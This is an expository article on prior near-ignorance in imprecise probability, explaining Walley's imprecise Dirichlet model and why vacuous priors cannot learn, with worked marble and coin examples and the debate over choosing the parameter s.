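# Prior near-ignorance, the imprecise Dirichlet model and the limits they set on learning

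## Sets of probabilities and the problem of starting from ignorance

Prior near-ignorance represents the beliefs of someone who begins an inquiry with almost no information. It belongs to the theory of imprecise probability, which represents a state of belief with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The theory's standard illustration comes from the statistician Peter Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996). Someone shakes a closed bag of marbles that nobody has looked inside, prepares to draw one, and asks for the probability that it will be red. They ask again after six draws have produced blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. The person answering does not know the proportions of the colours, or even which colours there are, so there is no agreed list of outcomes to start from.

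### The Bayesian answer depends on the list

Suppose for now that the list of k colours is settled. The bag holds them in unknown proportions θ = (θ₁, …, θₖ), which sum to 1. These proportions are the chances of the colours, and in the usual model they stay the same from draw to draw. For given chances, a sequence of draws in which colour i turns up aᵢ times has probability θ₁^a₁ × … × θₖ^aₖ. As a function of θ, this expression is the multinomial likelihood. For Walley's six draws, it is the cube of the chance of blue, times the square of the chance of green, times the chance of red.

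A Bayesian adds a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. The common choice is a Dirichlet distribution, with a density proportional to θ₁^(st₁ − 1) × … × θₖ^(stₖ − 1). Here t = (t₁, …, tₖ) is a list of positive numbers that sum to 1, and s is any positive number. Each tᵢ is the prior mean of θᵢ, while s is the total weight of the prior: the larger it is, the more tightly the distribution clusters around t. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood only adds exponents, so the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with aᵢ + stᵢ where the prior had stᵢ. The probability that the next marble has colour i is the expected value of θᵢ, which after n draws comes to

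(aᵢ + stᵢ) / (n + s).

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency aᵢ/n and the prior mean tᵢ, with weights n and s, as Bernard (2006) explains in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, a tutorial on Walley's method. The prior therefore has the same effect as s extra marbles drawn before the real ones.

Someone who knows nothing could choose a prior by Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, under which possibilities get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. Applied to the chances, the principle gives the uniform prior, which is the Dirichlet distribution with every stᵢ equal to 1 and s therefore equal to k. The probability of red before any draw is then 1/k, so it depends on how many possibilities are listed. It is 1/2 for someone who lists "red" and "not red" but 1/3 for someone who lists "red", "blue" and "any other colour", even though both have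 the same bag in front of them and the same lack of information about it.

After the six draws, the answer still depends on the list of colours. With one red marble among the six, the two lists give similar answers, 2/8 and 2/9, only because both lists are short. If someone distinguishes a hundred colours other than red, the answer is 2/107 (about 0.02). If someone splits red into a hundred shades and lumps everything else together, it is 101/107 (about 0.94). Bernard notes that over all possible lists the uniform prior's answers range from 0 to 1, whatever the draws have been. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, attributes the problem to the prior itself. A uniform prior over the proportions of three colours implies a density for any one colour's proportion that falls steadily as the proportion goes from 0 to 1. So a person who spreads belief evenly over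 three colours already leans against each of them when the question is "this colour or not?".

Other priors meant to express ignorance have the same problem. Harold Jeffreys's prior sets every stᵢ to 1/2 and Wilfred Perks's sets it to 1/k, but both still give red a starting probability of 1/k, which depends on how the colours are grouped. J. B. S. Haldane's prior sets every stᵢ to 0, so its predictions are the observed frequencies aᵢ/n, which regrouping the colours does not change. But its density has no finite total, so it is not a probability distribution, and if the first marble drawn is red, it treats red as certain on the next draw. Hutter calls such predictions unacceptably overconfident.

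Bernard raises a separate objection, that a single probability can describe both a complete lack of evidence and a great deal of balanced evidence. With two colours and any of the proper symmetric priors, the probability of red is 1/2 before the first draw and again 1/2 after two hundred draws that split evenly.

### Credal sets

The alternative is to represent a state of belief with a credal set (the philosopher Isaac Levi's term), which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one of the distributions. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Similarly, lower and upper expectations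 are the smallest and largest expected values of a quantity, such as the payoff of a bet. Walley interpreted them as prices, with the lower expectation of a bet being the most that a person with these beliefs would pay for it.

Suppose a hidden marble is either red or not, and a person's credal set contains every probability p of red from 0.2 to 0.6. A bet pays 10 if the marble is red and costs 5 if it is not. Its expected value is 15p − 5, so its lower expectation is −2 and its upper expectation is 4. These beliefs give the person no reason to take either side of the bet. If the set instead contains every p from 0 to 1, the lower and upper expectations become −5 and 10, the worst and best payoffs. Beliefs are called vacuous when, as here, their lower and upper values are the smallest and largest that logic allows.

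The standard way to learn from evidence is element-wise updating. The person discards every distribution that gave the evidence probability zero and conditions each of the others by Bayes' rule, and the results form the new set. Suppose a witness reports that the marble is red, and that this witness names the colour correctly 80 per cent of the time, whatever it is. Each probability p of red becomes 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)). The interval from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.5 to about 0.86, shifting upward as it should. For the person with vacuous beliefs, the interval stays at 0 to 1, because the formula leaves p = 0 and p = 1 unchanged.

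### Symmetry and embedding

Walley derived the vacuous model, the widest one available, from two principles that he took to be part of what ignorance means. Under the symmetry principle, someone with no information about the possible outcomes should hold the same beliefs when the outcomes are interchanged. Under the embedding principle, the probability of an event (or its lower and upper probability) must not depend on which other possibilities are listed with it. The assessment of red should be the same whether the rest of the list is "not red" or a hundred other colours. The uniform distribution satisfies the symmetry principle but violates the embedding principle, which is why it produced the conflicting probabilities 1/2 and 1/3.

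De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, credit Walley's 1991 book with the central result that, for a finite list of outcomes, the vacuous model is the only coherent one that satisfies both principles. If red had a lower probability c greater than zero, it would keep that lower probability by embedding when the list grew to N colours, and by symmetry each of the other colours would have it too. Every distribution in the credal set would then give each of the N colours at least c, so N times c could not exceed 1. Since N can be arbitrarily large, c must be zero. The same argument applies to a compound event such as "red or green", since a coarser list can treat it as a single possibility. Every event short of certainty therefore has lower probability 0, and its complement has upper probability 1.

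De Cooman and Miranda reach the same conclusion differently, by strengthening the symmetry principle to cover every way of mapping outcomes to outcomes, including maps that send them all to one. Under this stronger principle, an ignorant person who accepts a bet that loses money when the marble is red must also accept the version in which every colour pays what red pays, which is a certain loss. To avoid this, the person can accept only bets that never lose, which is the vacuous model.

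Their paper also explains what they see as Laplace's mistake. A person may know nothing about a coin, which could be fair, heavily loaded or two-headed, or may know that it is perfectly symmetrical. In both cases the person has no more reason to expect heads than tails, but in Walley's phrase, symmetry of evidence is not evidence of symmetry. Offered a choice between a bet that wins a euro on heads and loses a euro on tails and a bet with the outcomes reversed, the person is indifferent if the coin is known to be fair and undecided if nothing is known about it. If one of the bets is then improved by a cent, an indifferent person takes it, while an undecided person may remain undecided. A single probability distribution cannot represent this difference, because the only symmetrical one assigns 1/2 to each side. Many credal sets are symmetrical. For example, the set of all probabilities of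 heads from 0.3 to 0.7 is unchanged when heads and tails swap, and so is the set from 0 to 1.

All this depends on treating the credal set as the belief state itself. Some people instead treat it as partial knowledge of one correct distribution. De Cooman and Miranda concede that on this reading every candidate distribution in the set would have to be symmetrical, which leaves only the uniform distribution.

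### Who rejects the argument

Objective Bayesians hold that each state of information, including ignorance, determines one correct prior. Jeffreys's prior was an attempt to find it. Of the priors they have proposed for this problem, only Haldane's satisfies embedding. They can reply that the choice of a list of outcomes is information about the problem, so answers may properly vary with it. This seems fair for a die, whose six faces anyone can count, but much less convincing for the bag, where the person answering has to make up the list.

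Hutter disagrees in a different way, arguing that a single prior can do nearly as well as Walley's sets of priors. He considers independence from the grouping of colours desirable and credits Walley with achieving it. Hutter's proposed prior gives each computable value of θ a weight of 2^(−K(θ)), where K(θ) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs θ, so simple hypotheses start with more weight than complicated ones. Merging or splitting colours by any simple rule changes these weights by no more than a constant factor. Hutter also proves that the expected error of the resulting predictions, summed over an endless sequence, is at most proportional to the complexity of the true process.

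This guarantee is strong in the long run but weak for the first marble. It allows error up to an unspecified constant factor, and the answers 1/2 and 1/3 differ by a factor of only 1.5, so it could admit both. It is also hard to use in practice, because no program can compute K exactly.

Walley's principles still have support. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024), which uses a calculus that assigns weight to sets of outcomes, includes both among the properties that such a method should have. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009), Piatti, Zaffalon, Hutter and colleagues agree that the two principles characterise ignorance and lead to the vacuous model, but they question whether realistic statistical work can satisfy both.

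### Ignorance about the next marble and ignorance about the bag

Walley's result concerns beliefs about the next outcome and does not settle what an ignorant person should believe about the chances. The probability that the next marble is red is the expected chance of red, so it depends only on the mean of a distribution over the chances. Very different sets of distributions can have means that cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

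Two credal sets can give the same lower and upper probabilities for the next draw and still differ about later draws. Suppose each marble drawn from the bag is either red or not red, and let θ be the chance of red. One person has vacuous beliefs about θ, with a credal set that contains every distribution over the values from 0 to 1. Another is sure that the bag is either entirely red or entirely without red, and has vacuous beliefs only about which. Both give red a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 on the next draw. They disagree about the probability that two draws will differ in colour, which for a given θ is 2θ(1 − θ) and so at most 1/2. The first person can say only that it lies between 0 and 1/2, while the second says it is 0. After one red marble is drawn, the second person becomes certain that every later marble will be red, but the first person's interval for red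 still runs from 0 to 1.

The all-or-nothing set shows that beliefs can be vacuous about the next outcome yet far from vacuous overall, though nobody would recommend it as a model of ignorance. In Walley's proposal, a set of priors over the chances expresses near-ignorance if its lower and upper expectations are vacuous for some functions of θ but not for all. When the functions with vacuous expectations include the individual chances θ₁, …, θₖ, beliefs about the next outcome are also vacuous and, as Piatti and colleagues point out, satisfy both the symmetry principle and the embedding principle.

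The best-known example is Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM), which uses the set of all Dirichlet priors with a fixed total weight s and any mean vector t. Ryan Martin (2022), in his lectures *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, describes this set as almost vacuous. Since t is unrestricted, the mean of each θᵢ can take any value between 0 and 1, and so can the probability of each colour on the next draw. However, the model does restrict the expected product of two different chances. Logic allows this value to be as high as 1/4, but in the IDM with s = 2 it never exceeds 1/6.

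## Why a completely ignorant prior never learns

Walley made the imprecise Dirichlet model only almost vacuous because a completely vacuous prior never learns. Complete ignorance about the chances θ would require a credal set that contains every probability distribution over θ. In section 7.3.7 of his 1991 book, Walley showed that beliefs which start out vacuous stay vacuous under element-wise updating. Piatti and colleagues state that this holds for any type and amount of data. Philosophers call this failure to learn belief inertia, and they disagree about how much it counts against credal sets.

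### The proof

A point mass is a distribution that puts all its probability on one value, so someone whose beliefs are the point mass at θ* is certain that the proportions in the bag are exactly θ*. De Cooman and Zaffalon note in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* that when there are finitely many possibilities, the point masses are the corners of the vacuous credal set, and every other member is a mixture of them. The proof therefore depends on how Bayes' rule updates a point mass.

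Let L(θ) be the probability of the observed data when the chances are θ, and let f be any bounded function of the chances, such as the chance of red. For a prior P that gives the data positive probability, the posterior expectation of f is

∫ f(θ) L(θ) dP(θ) / ∫ L(θ) dP(θ).

If P is the point mass at θ*, this reduces to f(θ*)L(θ*) / L(θ*), which is f(θ*). The likelihood cancels as long as it is not zero, so the posterior expectations include every value that f takes at chances under which the data were possible. No other prior can give an expectation outside the range of these values, because the formula is then a weighted average of them. The lower and upper posterior expectations are therefore the infimum and supremum of f over the chances that the data do not rule out.

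Draws from the bag rule out very little, however many there are. The likelihood L(θ) is zero only if the chances θ give exactly zero to a colour that has been drawn. Some of the remaining values of θ are arbitrarily close to each excluded one, so a continuous function of θ has the same upper and lower bounds after the draws as before.

### Nine heads and one tail

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets nine heads and one tail. If the chance of heads is θ, this sequence has probability θ⁹(1 − θ). That is zero only when θ is 0 or 1, so the tosses rule out only those two values. Depending on the prior, the probability of heads on the next toss can still be any number strictly between 0 and 1.

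Some of the surviving values fit the data much better than others. The sequence has a probability of about 0.04 if θ is 0.9 and about 10⁻²⁷ if θ is 0.001. A Bayesian with a single prior that included both values would shift nearly all the weight from 0.001 to 0.9. But a prior that puts all its weight on 0.001 has none on 0.9 to begin with, so after updating it still gives heads a probability of 0.001. A bet that pays 100 euros on heads and costs one euro on tails therefore has a lower expectation of −1 euro both before and after the tosses, and it would still be −1 euro after a million tosses with 900,000 heads.

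A person who rules out very lopsided coins in advance still learns nothing from the tosses. Suppose the credal set contains every distribution over the chances from 0.1 to 0.9. The probability of heads then ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 before the first toss and after any number of tosses, because every point mass in the set gives positive probability to every finite sequence of tosses, so conditioning on the tosses leaves it unchanged. The range is narrower than 0 to 1 only because of what the person assumed at the start.

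Updating leaves the credal set in this example unchanged. For any distribution Q over the chances from 0.1 to 0.9, the set contains a prior that Bayes' rule turns into Q. That prior is Q divided by the likelihood and rescaled so that the total is 1. For instance, the set includes a prior with odds of 43,046,721 to 1 in favour of 0.1, and a person who starts with it ends up evenly divided between 0.1 and 0.9 after the ten tosses.

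In *The Geometry of Imprecise Inference*, the statistician Bickis describes families of priors in coordinates where Bayes' rule is a translation, moving every prior the same distance in the same direction. This can move a limited set of priors into a region where its members make similar predictions. But if the set already contains every distribution, the translation leaves it unchanged, and its members' predictions vary as widely as before.

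### Why a single prior escapes

A prior has full support if it gives positive probability to every interval of values of θ, the chance of heads, however short the interval. The uniform prior is an example. After nine heads and one tail, it gives heads a probability of 10/12, or about 0.83, on the next toss. Evidence can change the probabilities because the prior spreads them over different values of θ, and the likelihood favors the values that fit the data better. With more tosses, the probability concentrates around the true value of θ, since the prior gave positive probability to every interval around it.

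The set's lower and upper probabilities would still not move if we dropped the dogmatic members and kept only the priors with full support. This is true even though each remaining prior would eventually learn. Consider a prior that puts almost all its weight on θ = 0.001 and spreads the remaining 10⁻³⁰ uniformly over the other chances. The ten tosses have an average likelihood of 1/110 under the uniform part, compared with 10⁻²⁷ under θ = 0.001, but the uniform part starts with so little weight that it still has only about one part in 100,000 after the tosses. The updated probability of heads is therefore still about 0.001.

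After ten more tosses with the same result, this prior's probability of heads would jump to about 0.86. The same tosses would hardly change the probability given by a similar prior whose uniform part started with a weight of 10⁻⁶⁰. For any number of tosses, the set contains priors whose probabilities have hardly changed. Each member converges on the truth, but no number of tosses is enough to bring all of them close to it, and the lower and upper probabilities depend on the slowest to converge.

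A limit on this stubbornness restores learning. Course slides from NC State (2022) reproduce an example by the statistician Larry Wasserman in which every prior in the set is a mixture. A fixed prior has weight 1 − ε, and the remaining weight ε can go to any distribution at all. After the data, the lower probability of a hypothesis A about the chances is

(1 − ε)M(A) / ((1 − ε)M + εS).

Here M is the average likelihood under the fixed prior, M(A) is the part of that average that comes from chances in A, and S is the highest likelihood of any chance outside A. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, while ε = 1 makes the set of priors vacuous, so the lower probability is 0 whatever the data.

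Let the fixed prior be uniform, and let A be the hypothesis that the coin favours heads. If ε is 0.5, nine heads and one tail raise the lower probability of A from 0.25 to about 0.90. Even if ε is 0.99, these tosses raise it from 0.005 to about 0.09, and ten more with the same result raise it to about 0.73. Guaranteeing the uniform prior a one per cent share is therefore enough for learning. But the person is no longer completely ignorant about the next toss, since the initial probability of heads is limited to between 0.005 and 0.995.

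In *A discussion on learning and prior ignorance for sets of priors*, Benavoli and Zaffalon (2011) turn the tension between ignorance and learning into formal requirements. For the quantities about which a person claims ignorance, the lower and upper expectations must be vacuous at the start, and at least one must change after a single observation. The set of all distributions is vacuous about every function of the chances, but it fails the learning requirement for every continuous one. Wasserman's mixtures allow learning, but when ε is below 1 they are not vacuous about the next toss.

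### Ignorance about whole sequences

So far we have assumed that the coin has a fixed chance of heads and that, given this chance, the tosses are independent. A more ignorant person would not assume this. Their credal set would contain every distribution over sequences of tosses, including the point mass on each sequence. For example, it would contain the point mass on nine heads, then a tail, then heads forever, and the point mass on the same ten tosses followed by tails forever.

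Twenty tosses have 1,048,576 possible sequences. The first ten tosses eliminate all but 1,024 of them, of which 512 continue with heads and 512 with tails. The person has excluded 99.9 per cent of the possibilities, but heads on the next toss still has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Their beliefs do change about quantities that depend partly on past tosses. The total number of heads could have been anything from 0 to 20, and now must be between 9 and 19. But that range has narrowed only because the first ten tosses gave nine heads and one tail, and the person has learned nothing about the other ten.

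Changing the update rule does not help here. *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure* (2020) notes that the competing rules for conditioning lower probabilities agree when beliefs are vacuous over the whole space. They can disagree in the version with chances, where the person knows the probability of each toss outcome given θ.

Exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the outcomes does not matter, usually links past and future tosses. A credal set is exchangeable if every distribution in it gives the same probability to any two sequences that differ only in order. The vacuous set over sequences is not exchangeable, even though reordering the tosses leaves the set as a whole unchanged. It includes the point mass on a sequence that begins with nine heads and then a tail, which gives zero probability to the same sequence with that tail moved to the front. As in De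 Cooman and Miranda's argument about the unknown coin, beliefs can be symmetrical without including a belief that the thing they describe is symmetrical.

*Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) proves that exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence are determined by the lower expectations of polynomial functions of the chances. The chance of heads, θ, is one such function. Another is the probability that the next two tosses will differ, which is at most 1/2 under exchangeability, as it was for the marbles. The person with vacuous beliefs about sequences must allow it to be as high as 1. But exchangeability alone does not make some chances more plausible than others. If the credal set contains every exchangeable distribution, it is vacuous about θ, and the lower and upper probabilities of heads again remain 0 and 1 however many tosses are observed.

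### Evidence with lower probability zero

With a vacuous prior, one can still learn by elimination, as with the bag known to be either all red or without red. A less extreme example is a coin whose chance of heads must be one of the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. After nine heads and one tail, element-wise updating removes 0 and 1, so the range for the probability of heads narrows from [0, 1] to [0.1, 0.9]. Further tosses cannot narrow it, because each of the nine remaining values is compatible with every result.

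Even this much learning depends on a choice about how to condition. Before the tosses, the observed sequence had a lower probability of 0, because the point masses at 0 and 1 made it impossible. Bayes' rule cannot be applied to those distributions, since it would divide by zero. De Cooman and Zaffalon explain the choice by treating a conditional lower expectation as the highest price a person would pay for a bet, with the deal called off unless the specified evidence turns up. Walley's generalised Bayes rule sets this price so that the deal has a lower expectation of exactly zero. Only one price meets this condition if the evidence has positive lower probability.

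With the eleven-valued coin, many prices satisfy the generalised Bayes rule. Consider a bet that pays one euro if the next toss is heads, with the deal called off unless the first ten tosses go as they did. Under the point mass at 0, the deal is certain to be called off, so its expected gain is zero at any price. Every price from 0 to 0.1 euros therefore gives the deal a lower expectation of zero, as the rule requires. Natural extension takes the lowest of these prices, 0, which is the most cautious answer. Regular extension, which is another name for element-wise updating, takes the highest, 0.1.

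Natural extension and regular extension differ only when the evidence has a lower probability of zero and a positive upper probability. In that case natural extension makes the person's beliefs vacuous about everything except the evidence itself. Someone who has just seen the coin land tails can still give an upper probability of 1 to its being two-headed. Regular extension avoids this. It suits a person who accepts a bet whenever its lower expectation is at least zero and its upper expectation is positive.

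The choice between natural and regular extension matters a great deal for the imprecise Dirichlet model. Each colour starts with a lower probability of 0, so the model always conditions on evidence that had lower probability 0. De Cooman and Zaffalon note that natural extension would leave the model's inferences completely vacuous. Walley's model uses regular extension instead.

A theorem in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) shows that someone with vacuous beliefs about an event can learn about it only from evidence to which some distributions in the credal set give zero or arbitrarily small probability. A witness who sometimes misreports colours cannot supply such evidence. Suppose an event A has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1, and the evidence B has a positive lower probability b. Under any distribution in the set, the probability of A given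 B is at most the probability of A divided by b. Some distributions in the set make the probability of A arbitrarily small, so its lower probability given B is still 0. The same reasoning applied to the complement of A keeps the upper probability at 1. This holds however informative the credal set is in other respects.

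## How the imprecise Dirichlet model learns

The imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM) avoids belief inertia by leaving out priors that evidence can hardly move, such as the point mass at 0.001, which no number of marbles can outweigh. Its credal set contains every Dirichlet prior with the same total weight s and positive prior means t = (t₁, …, tₖ). A Dirichlet prior with s = 2 counts for only two marbles, so six real marbles outweigh it however lopsided its means are.

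Because a credal set is convex, the model also contains every mixture of these Dirichlet priors. Bernard points out that calculations can ignore the mixtures, since they don't change any lower or upper expectation.

### From a set of priors to an interval

Under element-wise updating, each prior gives colour i a probability of (aᵢ + stᵢ) / (n + s) on the next draw, where aᵢ of the n draws so far had that colour. The priors differ here only in tᵢ, which can be arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1. The lower and upper probabilities of colour i are therefore

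aᵢ / (n + s) and (aᵢ + s) / (n + s).

The lower probability of colour i is the frequency it would have if s more marbles had been drawn and none were that colour, and the upper probability is the frequency it would have if all s were. The observed frequency aᵢ/n lies between these two bounds. The distance between them is s / (n + s), whatever colours have been drawn, so it is 1 before the first draw, 1/2 after s draws, and close to 0 after many.

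Walley's sample is blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s = 2, the interval for the probability of red starts at 0 to 1. Over the first five draws, none of them red, its upper end falls to 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/3 and then 2/7, while its lower end stays at 0. The sixth marble is red, and the interval becomes 1/8 to 3/8. With s = 1 it would be 1/7 to 2/7. Lee reworked Walley's examples for the software package imprecise101 and obtained the same figures.

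For the coin that landed heads in nine of ten tosses, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives a probability of heads on the next toss between 9/12 and 11/12. The bet that pays 100 euros on heads and costs one euro on tails therefore has a lower expectation of 74.75 euros. Under the vacuous prior, its lower expectation stayed at −1 euro.

Walley also analysed medical trials of two treatments for newborn babies with heart and lung failure. In the data Lee uses, six of ten babies survived under conventional treatment and nine of nine survived on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. With a separate model for each group and s = 2, the next baby's probability of survival is between 0.50 and 0.67 under conventional treatment and between 0.82 and 1 on ECMO. The intervals do not overlap, so despite the small samples, every choice of priors from the two sets gives the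 next baby a higher probability of survival on ECMO.

The same posteriors also give probabilities for statements about the chances themselves, such as the statement that at least half of the marble bag is red. After the six draws, with s = 2, its lower probability is about 0.008, found by treating the two hidden marbles as not red. Its upper probability is about 0.23, found by treating both as red.

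For some questions, the interval stays wide even after a lot of data. Bernard gives the example of 100 draws with no red marbles, and asks whether the chance of red exceeds one in a thousand. With s = 1, the lower probability that it does is 0 and the upper probability is 0.905. The draws are not enough to decide, because a bag with exactly one red marble per thousand would produce no red in 100 draws about 90 per cent of the time. Bernard uses this example to argue against the common claim that reasonable priors all lead to similar conclusions once the sample is large.

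### Why the grouping of colours does not matter

The bounds do not depend on the number of colours, k. A person who lists "red" and "not red" gets the same interval for red as a person who lists red and a hundred other colours, if both use the same s.

This works because merging colours in a Dirichlet distribution adds their prior weights. If blue and green have weights st₁ and st₂, the merged colour has weight st₁ + st₂, and the total over all colours is still s. Merging colours therefore turns the IDM for the long list into the IDM for the short list, with the same s. Merging before updating gives the same result as merging afterwards.

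A single Dirichlet prior with a positive total weight cannot do this and also treat the colours alike. It must divide its weight s among the listed colours, and an even division gives red a larger share when someone splits red into shades. Haldane's prior avoids the problem only because it has no weight to divide. The IDM contains a prior for every division, so relabelling the colours leaves its set of priors unchanged. The uniform prior and Jeffreys's prior have the further defect that their total weight grows with the number of colours listed.

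The table shows the probability of red after Walley's six draws under three different lists.

| Prior | Red; not red | Red; 100 other colours | 100 shades of red; not red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Perks | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Jeffreys | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Laplace (uniform) | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| IDM, s = 1 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| IDM, s = 2 | 0.13 to 0.38 | 0.13 to 0.38 | 0.13 to 0.38 |

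Perks's prior always has a total weight of 1, and Bernard notes that its results over all possible lists of categories fill exactly the interval that the IDM gives with s = 1. The IDM's imprecision in this case therefore equals the amount that results under Perks's prior can vary with the arbitrary choice of list.

### What the model assumes

The IDM is vacuous about each colour's chance but not about how the chances combine. Under a Dirichlet prior, the expected product of the chances of two different colours is

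E(θᵢθⱼ) = s tᵢtⱼ / (s + 1).

The product tᵢtⱼ is largest when both means are 1/2, so the upper expectation is s / (4(s + 1)). This is 1/8 for s = 1 and 1/6 for s = 2, both below the logical maximum of 1/4.

Suppose the only colours are red and blue. The first two draws differ if they come out red then blue or blue then red, so the probability that they differ is twice the expected product of the two colours' proportions. With s = 2, this probability is at most 1/3, whereas two draws from a bag that is half red and half blue would differ half the time. The model therefore starts with a definite assumption that colours tend to repeat.

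This opinion makes learning possible. Suppose a prior gives red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw, and let d be the probability it gives to the first two draws being different. The probability that both are red is then 1/2 − d/2. Dividing by 1/2, the probability that the first is red, gives 1 − d as the probability of a second red marble after a first. If d is 1/2, seeing a red marble leaves the probability of red at 1/2, and the person has learned nothing. If d is at most 1/3, the probability rises to at least 2/3. The vacuous set has no such limit on d, since it includes the point mass on an evenly mixed bag, for which d is 1/2.

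The commitment is stronger than the word "near-ignorance" suggests. A person who knows nothing at all about a coin would give an upper probability of 1 to its chance of heads being between 0.49 and 0.51. In the IDM with s = 2, the upper probability is only 0.02, which comes from the uniform prior, the one most favourable to this hypothesis. Someone who uses the model therefore considers a nearly fair coin very unlikely before tossing it. Data can reverse this, since 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses would raise the lower probability to about 0.95.

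As s grows, the limit on E(θᵢθⱼ) loosens and learning slows. If s has no upper bound, the set contains mixtures that approximate every distribution over the chances, and the model is vacuous before and after any data. As s approaches 0, the probability that two draws differ also approaches 0. The priors then concentrate on bags of a single colour, so seeing one marble makes a person nearly certain of the colour of the next. Bernard describes the two extremes as never learning anything and learning too quickly.

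### Choosing s

*Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) reports that Walley suggested a value of s between 1 and 2. The IDM satisfies the symmetry and embedding principles for every positive s, so neither principle determines which value to use. The argument for 1 or 2 comes from comparing the IDM with other methods. Intervals for a larger s always contain those for a smaller s, so one can find how large s must be for the interval to include the answers of other reasonable methods.

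Any positive s covers Haldane's prior, and s = 1 covers Perks's. Jeffreys's prior requires s to be at least k/2, and Laplace's requires at least k. With two colours, s = 2 therefore covers all four. With a hundred colours, covering Laplace's prior would take s = 100, and a hundred draws would then only halve the width of the interval. Bernard rejects such a large s because he thinks Jeffreys's and Laplace's priors give unreasonable answers anyway when there are many colours.

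A separate argument for s = 1 comes from frequentist statistics, which judges a method by how often it would be right in repeated samples. In 1964 A. R. Thatcher studied how to predict the number of successes in future trials from the number in past trials. He looked for a prior whose Bayesian limits for the number of future successes would match the frequentist confidence limits. The upper limits match only if the prior adds one success to the data, and the lower limits match only if it adds one failure, so no single prior matches both. Thatcher suggested that the solution might be to drop the requirement for a single prior. The two priors he found are the extreme members of the IDM with s = 1.

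Tests of hypotheses lead to the same value. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times and tails twice, and we test the hypothesis that it does not favour heads. The usual test calculates the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this favourable to heads. If the experimenter planned ten tosses, this probability is 56/1024, or 0.055, which just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If the plan was to toss until the second tail, it is 20/1024, or 0.020, so the same ten tosses count as significant. Counting only results strictly more favourable to heads than the observed one can lower the figure to 11/1024.

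The IDM with s = 1 gives the hypothesis a lower probability of 11/1024 and an upper probability of 56/1024, whatever the experimenter's plan for stopping. Bernard proved that the model's bounds with s = 1 enclose all these frequentist answers for any counts. In 2002 Walley extended the result to a broad class of stopping plans, in which an experimenter who would stop at some point would also stop if there were one more toss. Bernard regards this as a strong argument for making s at least 1.

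The arguments for s = 2 come from problems with more categories. Suppose each marble carries a whole number from 1 to 100, and we want to estimate the average number in the bag. Laplace's prior over the hundred numbers, which is meant to express ignorance, implies that the average is close to 50.5, with a standard deviation of only about 3. Bernard found that a prior with weight 1 on the lowest number, weight 1 on the highest and almost none on the others spreads belief evenly over the possible averages. Its total weight is 2, so the model includes it only if s is at least 2.

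In another example, Bernard sorts 19 items by two yes-or-no properties and calculates the probability that the properties are not positively associated. The four standard priors give answers from 0.043 to 0.063, and the IDM with s = 1 gives an interval from 0.025 to 0.088, which contains all four. Fisher's exact test, the usual frequentist method, gives 0.017 or 0.130, depending on whether the observed table counts as extreme. The IDM needs s = 2 to cover both values, which gives an interval from 0.015 to 0.144.

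Bernard published a review of the model in 2005, and in his lectures the next year he still described the choice of s as unsettled, especially when there are many categories. Comparison with other methods shows only that s should not be too small, and he hoped a new principle would set an upper limit.

### Objections to the model

The most obvious objection is that s is arbitrary, since a person with no information has no information about s either. But someone who picks a single Dirichlet prior must choose both its total weight and its means. The choice of s also matters less as evidence comes in. After 100 draws, the interval for the next marble is about 0.01 wide with s = 1 and 0.02 wide with s = 2. The choice matters most in small samples and in problems like the 19 items, where the whole interval is below 0.1 with s = 1 but not with s = 2.

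The Royal Statistical Society published Walley's paper with comments from other statisticians. Coolen and Augustin (2005) summarise the main criticisms in *Learning from multinomial data* and report that Walley shared some of them. Several commentators thought the model was not cautious enough. After a single marble, the lower probability that the next will have the same colour is 1/(1 + s), which is 1/2 for s = 1 and 1/3 for s = 2. This seems high for someone who knew nothing before seeing that marble.

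A larger s would reduce this figure but widen the probability intervals. To bring the figure down to 1/10 we would need s = 9, and the probability of heads for the coin with nine heads in ten tosses would then range from 0.47 to 0.95. The model also has an odd property that no choice of s removes. With two colours and s = 2, the lower probability that the first two marbles will match is 2/3 before either is drawn, but it drops to 1/3 once the first marble is out, whichever colour it is. Before the draw, the least favourable prior has an expected proportion of red of one half, but after a red marble the least favourable prior is one whose expected proportion of red was initially close to zero.

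The commentators also objected that the IDM's bounds on the probability of a new colour do not depend on how many different colours have turned up. Ten marbles of one colour suggest a bag with little variety, while ten marbles of ten colours suggest that the next may well be new. With s = 2, the bounds are 0 and 1/6 in both cases. They are also the same for a particular unseen colour, such as purple, as for any unseen colour at all. Both features arise because the bounds do not depend on how colours are grouped, and "purple" and "any colour not yet seen" are each a single category with a count of zero. Walley and Bernard's later version of the model, which describes the draws directly without the unknown chances, gives the same intervals, so the same criticism applies.

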